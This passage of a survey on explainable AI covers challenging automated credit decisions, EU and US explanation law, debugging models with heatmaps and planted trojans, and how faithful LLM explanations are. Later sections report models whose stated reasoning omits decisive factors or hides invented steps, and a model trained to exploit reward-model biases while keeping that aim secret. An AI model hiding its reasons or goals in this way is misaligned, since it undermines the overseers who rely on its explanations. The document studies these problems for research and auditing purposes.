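Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times with different random seeds, and 40 of the resulting models would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 models get it wrong. In general, if the recorded features are accurate, the chance that a randomly drawn model decides wrongly is at least

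$$\min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

The bound describes the lender's choice of model and doesn't give the chance that a particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 60 models that refuse are right, including the lender's. The bound can also be low when the applicant has a strong case. If 95 models would approve the applicant and the lender happens to use one of the five that would refuse, the bound is only 5%. Still, disagreement among models shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at the application again.

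A second kind of evidence is an error in the data. The lender's file might include a court judgment against someone else with the applicant's name. If the model approves the application once the lender removes the judgment, the refusal should not stand. This argument assumes that the model is right when its data are right, but a lender that uses the model can hardly deny that. To make the argument, the applicant needs to see the data and find out what the model would decide with corrected values.

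The third is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, with the best possible models, using additional information never increases the average number of wrong decisions. But this assumes that the lender sees the information whether it helps or hurts the applicant. Applicants will mostly volunteer good news, so the lender has to allow for what they leave out. The lender also has no model of how an arbitrary new fact affects repayment, so the applicant has to argue that it matters.

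Supplying this evidence would burden the lender, which would have to train many models that all meet its fairness standards, risk exposing trade secrets and answer every submission. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender cannot support challenges properly, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

### Which errors counterfactuals do reveal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. By that standard, the applicant who would have done better by asking for 38 more may have grounds for a review. If the two requests deserve the same decision, one of the tree's two answers is wrong, and a person could check which.

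They find counterfactuals most useful for exposing discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues left out. If an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had the applicant been white, with everything else the same, that alone can be grounds for demanding a reversal, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

Counterfactual methods are usually designed to give advice on recourse, which should include only things people can change. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't change, such as race or age. A method that filters out unchangeable features therefore removes the counterfactuals that would reveal discrimination, so one explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes.

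Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their gender were changed, but accept them if both were changed. With $k$ yes/no characteristics that the model should not use, there are $2^k - 1$ combinations of changes to test, or 31 for five characteristics.

Sometimes the right counterfactual is only part of what someone needs to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. To contest this, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and that the illness did not affect his work.

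In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a generally accurate model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would have predicted a lower risk if he ate meat. Such a pattern usually arises because vegan diets contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

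Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because its records put an applicant's debts at 50% of income, when the true figure is 35%. A counterfactual showing that the bank would approve anyone below 40% would alert her to the mistake, but one showing that it would approve her with a larger deposit would not. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could ask her to check the records it holds on her.

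Their main proposal is to let people choose a limited number of changes and see how the model would respond. Behm could then have tested his own suspicions instead of being told, for example, that a PhD would have got him the job. This would also make it harder for a company to show only the counterfactuals that suit it. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people query the model, though mainly to test corrections to their data.

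Queries have to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's private data. A person who gets only a few queries may waste them. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge could help, but accept that this removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap solution. Neither paper tests its proposals on people contesting real decisions.

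### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that companies make about people solely by automated means. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted the word "decision" broadly in a case about credit scoring.

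The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated her credit was very good.

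The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company also can't withhold an explanation on the grounds that its system is complex. The Court did not assess any particular explanation method, but its wording appears to rule out an explanation that is easy to understand but describes the model inaccurately.

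The judgment also supports a more favorable view of counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues take. They argue that counterfactuals are not enough to satisfy the right to contest a decision. But the Court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. It said this even though it considered the explanation's main purpose to be helping people express their point of view and contest the decision.

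Other rights resolve part of this conflict by supplying some of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want. The Court noted that people can check their data under a separate right of access. The right to express a point of view gives them a chance to submit facts that the model overlooked. The legal basis for information about disagreeing models is much weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a recital that calls on companies to minimize the risk of errors. Recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation but are not binding.

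The Austrian court had also asked whether a customer must be able to verify the explanation. An expert it appointed thought that verification would require the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores that the company had calculated in the same way over a year. The Court of Justice did not give customers a general right to all this. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

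### Newer rights in the EU

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply when a person makes the decision with a model's help, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the article applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

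It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the sections of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them. For uses such as credit scoring, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not amend Article 86, so the right formally exists but depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

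The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a type of system lawfully on the market by the new date can stay there without additional obligations until its design changes significantly.

Borrowers have a more specific right under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't based solely on that processing. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, describes the GDPR as the core of people's rights to an explanation, with the AI Act and this directive adding finishing touches. For a refused borrower,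 though, the directive's addition is substantial because it links the explanation to a review.

### American notices

The United States has no equivalent general right to a review. Refused applicants instead get an adverse action notice listing the principal reasons for the refusal. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants refused because of a credit report can get a free copy of it and dispute any errors.

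Reasons that are useless for recourse can still help someone find an error. A person who has never missed a payment can't act on the reason "missed payments", but seeing it gives them cause to check their file. But the notice helps only if it lists the faulty item. If the lender picks the reasons with an unstable method, the error might appear in one notice and not in another.

### Do existing methods meet these duties?

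Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. They concluded that explanations need different properties in each area and that current methods don't fully provide them. The methods were particularly weak on faithfulness and on estimating how certain an explanation is.

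*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) applies a similar approach to the AI Act. A legal expert grouped the Act's duties by who must receive an explanation and what it must cover. The researchers then marked faithfulness, robustness and complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each duty, and used these ratings to rank methods. They still found a gap between the methods and the law. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanations focuses on technical metrics and pays little attention to legal compliance.

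Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave a person without grounds for getting a decision reversed, so better methods would not solve every problem. Franke (2025) proposes treating explanations of credit scores as a public good and creating an institution to act as a go-between for consumers and scoring companies. It could employ the case workers that Huang and Grote have in mind. It could also query a model for many customers without revealing the model to any of them, but it would need the legal power to make scoring companies answer.

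## Can explanations help developers find faults, including in large language models?

A developer can do more with an explanation than a rejected applicant can. If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, the developer can change that part of the image, run the model again, and retrain it if the suspicion is right. The best-known successes of local explanations happened this way.

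### Faults that heatmaps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, LRP heatmaps of one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Heatmaps of the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags before. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

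They also made heatmaps of a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. The heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score without limit by nudging the table, which a real machine would penalize.

But the researchers missed a fault in their own image network when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. Their software padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding to recognize airplanes. They found this only after a program grouped similar heatmaps, which made the unusual ones stand out.

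In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, following the methods of several recent papers. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted image edges, arrows, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions towards the marker's source significantly more than swapping random patches did.

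DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect shortcuts before they saw any map, because they knew how the data had been put together. The maps helped them work out which shortcuts the networks used. Testing at another hospital could not have been enough to identify them, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position in the image, also worked on the second dataset.

Without an experiment like the marker swap, a map may not show whether a model relies on the features it highlights. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that gradient maps highlighted tubes, monitor wires and annotations as well as relevant parts of the chest, but describes this only as a possible reliance on shortcuts.

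### Planting a fault and looking for it

Success stories don't show how often heatmaps miss a fault. To measure this, researchers build faults into models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

For the first, they placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The methods detected this fairly well. Their maps were close to their maps for the background alone, with similarities between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. On a stricter test, which compared the maps with an ideal map that had all its weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

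For the second fault, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The map for a mislabeled image looked much like the map for the same image with its correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. This is unsurprising because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a dog is in the same place whether it is labeled "dog" or "bird".

The other two faults were accidentally randomized weights, which the randomization tests also cover, and input images unlike the training data. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given images of clothing, its maps could look similar to those from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. A developer judging by eye could miss the mismatch.

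The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each saw a model's predictions with one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the company should sell the model. The median ratings for the three heatmaps were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. But the testers rejected the wrongly trained model mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. For a model that relied on backgrounds, most said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected. Even so, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers recommended selling it.

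### Faults the tester does not know to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background mattered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the tester does not know which feature matters. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a false clue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the clue switched more than 85% of its other predictions to that class, and normal if every clue they tested switched fewer than 10%.

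For hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the faulty model's maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with similarities from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. Someone who supplied a tagged image could therefore use the maps to confirm the fault. But the normal model's maps of tagged images also resembled the tag-only map (0.46 to 0.61), although this model ignored the tag. On dog photographs, gradient maps were closer to the tag-only map for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). No method reliably revealed a reliance on blur.

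A tester who doesn't know about the tag may see only untagged images. On these, maps of the faulty and normal models had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown clue. This may be too pessimistic. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so the fault did alter the maps for three of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown false clues. But a developer rarely has a faultless copy of the model for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show which model is at fault.

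The researchers then showed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median rating for faulty models, again on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What people saw with the predictions | Not warned about false clues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

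Explanations made people more doubtful, but the only group that rejected the faulty models had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as stripes, so a tool like this can find only the faults that somebody has thought of.

### Triggers that are missing from the test data

Another kind of planted fault is a *trojan*, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in one image network. One trojan made the network label pictures that had a smiley-face patch as bullfrogs, and it worked 95.8% of the time. Another made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas, and it worked 30.8% of the time.

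Casper and colleagues first made the task easy by giving 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger patch, and measured how well each method's map picked out the patch. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the score changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values beat it only slightly on average. Occlusion suits compact patches, but they note that it works less well on very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

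A developer looking for an unknown trojan would not have the triggered images. If a trigger appears in a share $p$ of the data, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen explanations include at least one case of it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so ten random heatmaps of horses would include a tagged one 89% of the time. Casper and colleagues put each trigger patch on one training image in 3,000. At that rate, 100 random heatmaps would include a given patch about 3% of the time, and heatmaps from a clean test set never would. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) likewise argues that successful debugging depends on which cases people inspect. A program that groups the heatmaps for a whole dataset, like the one that found the airplane padding, removes the need to choose cases, but the dataset still has to contain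 the trigger.

Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that generate images from scratch to push the network towards a chosen answer. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best single methods, people were right less than half the time. None of the methods worked for trojans whose trigger was a visual style, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of jelly beans. Naturally occurring faults may be harder to find, because planting a trojan creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer.

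These tests suggest that explanations are better at confirming a suspected fault than at revealing an unsuspected one. That limits their value, because a developer who suspects a fault can often test for it directly. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari would have shown that the horse classifier relied on the tag, even without a heatmap. But a heatmap can give a developer the idea for such a test, as it did for the horse classifier, where the tag was visible, common and always in a similar place.

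### Scoring the words in a prompt

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a large language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Token attribution scores each token in the prompt for its contribution to one token in the answer. A 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer would therefore produce 600,000 scores, and somebody has to decide which to look at or how to combine them.

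*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for the tokens in documents supplied with a question. Exact values would normally take far too long to compute, so the method approximates text generation with a nearest-neighbor model, for which a fast exact algorithm exists. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbor model, but how well they describe the language model depends on how closely the two models match. LIME has the same weakness.

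The choice of baseline affects the scores here too. Suppose a model reads "The loan was not approved" and gives a 95% chance that the applicant was refused. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, and the chance might fall to 5%, which gives the word a score of 0.90. Replacing "not" with a blank leaves the outcome open, so the chance might fall only to 50%, which gives a score of 0.45.

The way the text is split also affects the scores. Suppose a model flags a message only if it contains both "refund" and "denied". If an analyst scores whole words, with deletion as the baseline, each word has a Shapley value of ½. If the analyst scores tokens and the software splits "denied" into two, all three pieces are necessary and each gets ⅓. The score for "refund" falls, although neither the message nor the model has changed. The same thing happened in the lender example when the file recorded debt in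 two columns.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary language. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used tasks designed to bias models' answers, and found that the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that whether an explanation faithfully reflects the model's reasoning depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. They concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

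In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. It cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills in one trial and the older woman's experience in another, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

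To measure this more generally, they had a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers then shifts. They compared these effects with how often the explanations cited each concept as an influence:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{effect of each concept},\ \text{how often explanations cite it}\big)$$

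A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. Two questions had low scores. One described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The other described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked about her long-term treatment.

| Model and question | Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
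|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bake sale | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, bake sale | The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the bake-sale question could not be settled, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the evidence was the same. They suspect that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social groups. If so, its explanations leave out a safety precaution rather than a prejudice.

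Over 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty is large (GPT-4o's score for social bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86), so these results don't establish how the models rank. A model can also score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which clearly affected its answers.

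These models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without this step. That study used only one kind of test, in which the prompt hints at the answer the user prefers. Other work that *Lie to Me* reviews found that a model's reasoning can look faithful and still leave out factors that someone monitoring it would need to know about.

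Stated reasons share some of the faults of LIME and SHAP. They can omit what changed the answer, and fluent wording may make readers less likely to notice the omission. They are also unstable. GPT-3.5 cited age in 62% of its explanations for the first nursing question, so two random runs would differ on whether they mentioned age about 47% of the time. Some of this variation may occur because the answers also varied.

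Unlike a SHAP chart, which cannot affect the prediction it explains, reasoning that a model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for every later token. Researchers can therefore test its role by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rephrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the text influenced the answer, but it could still be an incomplete explanation. For example, a sentence about a candidate's skills can influence the choice of nurse without being the reason the model favored women.

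### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Attribution graphs are meant to explain a model's output using its internal activity rather than the model's own account of how it produced the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for most of the model's neurons. The replacement is made of *features*, units that are rarely active and often represent one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

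On its own, the replacement is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. So for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. They also freeze attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text, in the state it had for that prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the total input to feature $t$ is a sum over earlier features $s$ (and other sources, such as the words of the prompt):

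$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The explanation is a graph of these contributions with the weak ones removed.

This method resembles LIME in using a simpler model to stand in for the real one around a single input, and SHAP in dividing a total into a sum of parts. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve by its slope at one point. Unlike in LIME, corrections force the replacement to match the original exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

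Unlike LIME and SHAP, however, a graph describes intermediate steps, which researchers can test in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They could not have predicted this from a list of scores for the words in the prompt. Another graph showed that the model had worked backwards from a target answer and invented an intermediate result to fit, which its written reasoning did not disclose.

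The researchers acknowledge that they reached a satisfying understanding of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The graphs don't show why attention moved information where it did, and nobody can interpret the correction terms. People also have to use judgment to group and name the features. Some interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

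They also tried the method on a fault they had planted. They trained a version of the model to give answers that suit the known biases of *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested second poem from about 48% to 12%. Most of the influence on another planted habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, ran through other paths.

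The researchers knew what they had planted, so this resembles the test with a known hospital tag more than a search for an unknown fault. Lindsey and colleagues think the method could eventually help with safety audits, but warn that for now it would very likely miss the computation that mattered.

Later work has mostly made the graphs easier to produce and read. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), open-source software now computes them and a public website displays them for selected models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to models that read images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, so far for one model and a limited set of tasks. It also begins to compare graphs built from features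 with graphs built from the original neurons, which could help show how much an explanation depends on the choice of replacement.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) comes closer to everyday debugging by trying to infer from the graph whether code written by a language model is correct. It uses a small model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. A developer can usually check a program that short by running it.

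## Are the failures unavoidable in principle?

Some of the failures described so far come from particular methods and could be fixed with better software. Between 2022 and 2026, three groups of researchers proved theorems about failures that would remain. These theorems concern a single fixed model, unlike the theorem about retraining. Each makes assumptions about how flexible the model is and what people want from the explanation, so its practical importance depends on how well those assumptions hold.

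### When the scores have to add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

where $X'$ is a random baseline input. A method is *linear* if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, so that in an additive model each feature's score comes from its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

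The researchers asked whether someone can work out from such scores how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. A one-feature example shows the difficulty. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of two equally likely points, 0.8 and −0.8. The output at 1 is 0, and the outputs at the baseline points are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. Because there is only one feature, every complete method has to assign it the whole difference between the output and the baseline average, so the attribution is −0.64. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11.

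The score is negative because it compares $x = 1$ with points elsewhere, and one of those points has a high output. A reader also can't treat −0.64 as a sign of a positive slope. The straight line $g(x) = 0.64 - 0.64x$ has a negative slope, but its output at $x = 1$ is also 0 and its baseline average is also 0.64, so its attribution is −0.64 too. If a reader who sees −0.64 concludes with probability $p$ that the output rises with $x$, the reader is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$.

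The theorem extends this to any test that uses the scores of a complete and linear method. Let *sensitivity* be the chance that the test detects a certain behavior in a model that has it, and *specificity* the chance that it correctly finds the behavior absent, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing does equally well. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

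The proof constructs pairs of models like $f$ and $g$. In an additive model, a feature's score is its term's value at the input minus the term's average over the baseline. One can therefore choose any behavior near the input, then raise or lower the term elsewhere until the average produces the desired score. This works only if some of the baseline lies away from the input and the model class is flexible enough to include both models. Neural networks are easily flexible enough, but linear models aren't. When the lender with the points system used a baseline of five years in the job, the applicant with one year had a job score of −12. If the model is linear, only a slope of 3 points per year can produce that score.

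Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained neural networks. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

Their alternative is to state the question precisely and run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the example above, one evaluation at 1.1 is enough to show that a rise of 0.1 increases the output. Developers and auditors with access to the model can do this, but a refused applicant usually cannot.

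Another option is to give up the two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that deliberately avoids both because of this theorem. Its scores don't have to add up to the prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but its scores still need testing.

### When advice has to jump

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a method designed specifically to point people towards a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) showed in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no such method can be stable for every model.

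Here, an explanation is an arrow, with one number per feature giving the direction and relative size of the change. A person can change their input by at most a distance $\delta$ and wants to reach a goal, such as raising the output by at least $\tau$. An explanation is *recourse sensitive* if the arrow points towards an input that meets the goal whenever one is within reach. If several directions work, any of them will do, and if none works, the arrow can be anything. An explanation is *robust* if the arrow changes continuously with the input.

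The theorem applies to any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, as long as the goal is achievable and not already met. For every such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ illustrates the proof. Suppose people can move up to 2 units and want to raise the output by at least 1. Moving 2 units to the left changes the output by

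$$(x-2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x$$

which is at least 1 when $x \le 0.75$. By symmetry, moving right works when $x \ge -0.75$. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the arrow must be negative, and above 0.75 it must be positive. A continuous arrow has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can reach the goal, so an arrow of zero fails one of them.

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail to give recourse. For $x^2$ it returns $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, although moving one unit in either direction would be enough to get the desired outcome. Nearest counterfactuals always give recourse when it is possible, so they must sometimes change abruptly. If a model accepts everyone outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the nearest accepted point is to the right for someone at (0.01, 0) but to the left for someone at (−0.01, 0).

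The researchers based their practical example on Van Erven's struggle to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. They made 53 simple profile pictures and a model that accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between person and background is large enough. The user could have got one rejected picture accepted by darkening the background, but the maps for it were flat. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, and so did LIME with its default patches. When the researchers used the person and the background as LIME's two patches, it gave every pixel a large positive score, while SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one. None of these maps helped, because brightening or darkening the whole picture leaves the contrast unchanged.

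Both properties are possible for some models. Nearest counterfactuals never jump if the approved region is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two approved points stays inside it. The region is convex if a lender requires at least five years in a job and at least £5,000 in savings, but not if the lender requires only one of the two. Under the second rule, if one year counts the same as £1,000, the nearest counterfactual for an applicant with 3.1 years and £3,000 has more years in the job, while the nearest for an applicant with 3 years and £3,100 has more savings.

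Hardly anyone is exactly at a point where the nearest counterfactual jumps, because these points typically have zero total volume. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone near such a point has a close neighbor who gets very different advice. They expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared feature added.

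For someone who wants a loan, an abrupt switch between two pieces of good advice does little harm. Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness when the two conflict, and suggest giving people every direction that works. Both applicants above would then see that they could qualify through the job or through savings, and their advice would be nearly identical. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to explanations that give a single direction, but not to those that give several.

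### What an explanation rules out

These two theorems are about readers who want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation provides any information about a model's other predictions (version dated 30 November 2026).

In their framework, a reader starts with background knowledge in the form of a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the lender might be using. Learning the prediction for an input $x_0$ narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models in the class with the same output at $x_0$. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which that explanation is also correct. Now take a random sample $S$ of other inputs. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it rules out a set of predictions on $S$ that was possible before:

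$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $|_S$ means that only the predictions on the sample count.

In the case of the original lender, an explanation can reveal the whole model. Suppose applicant (0,0) knows that the lender uses some yes/no rule based on job and debt, and that the four types of applicant are equally common. There are 16 such rules, and eight of them refuse this applicant. Only one of those eight gives SHAP values of −0.125 for both features, and it approves only people with both a stable job and low debt.

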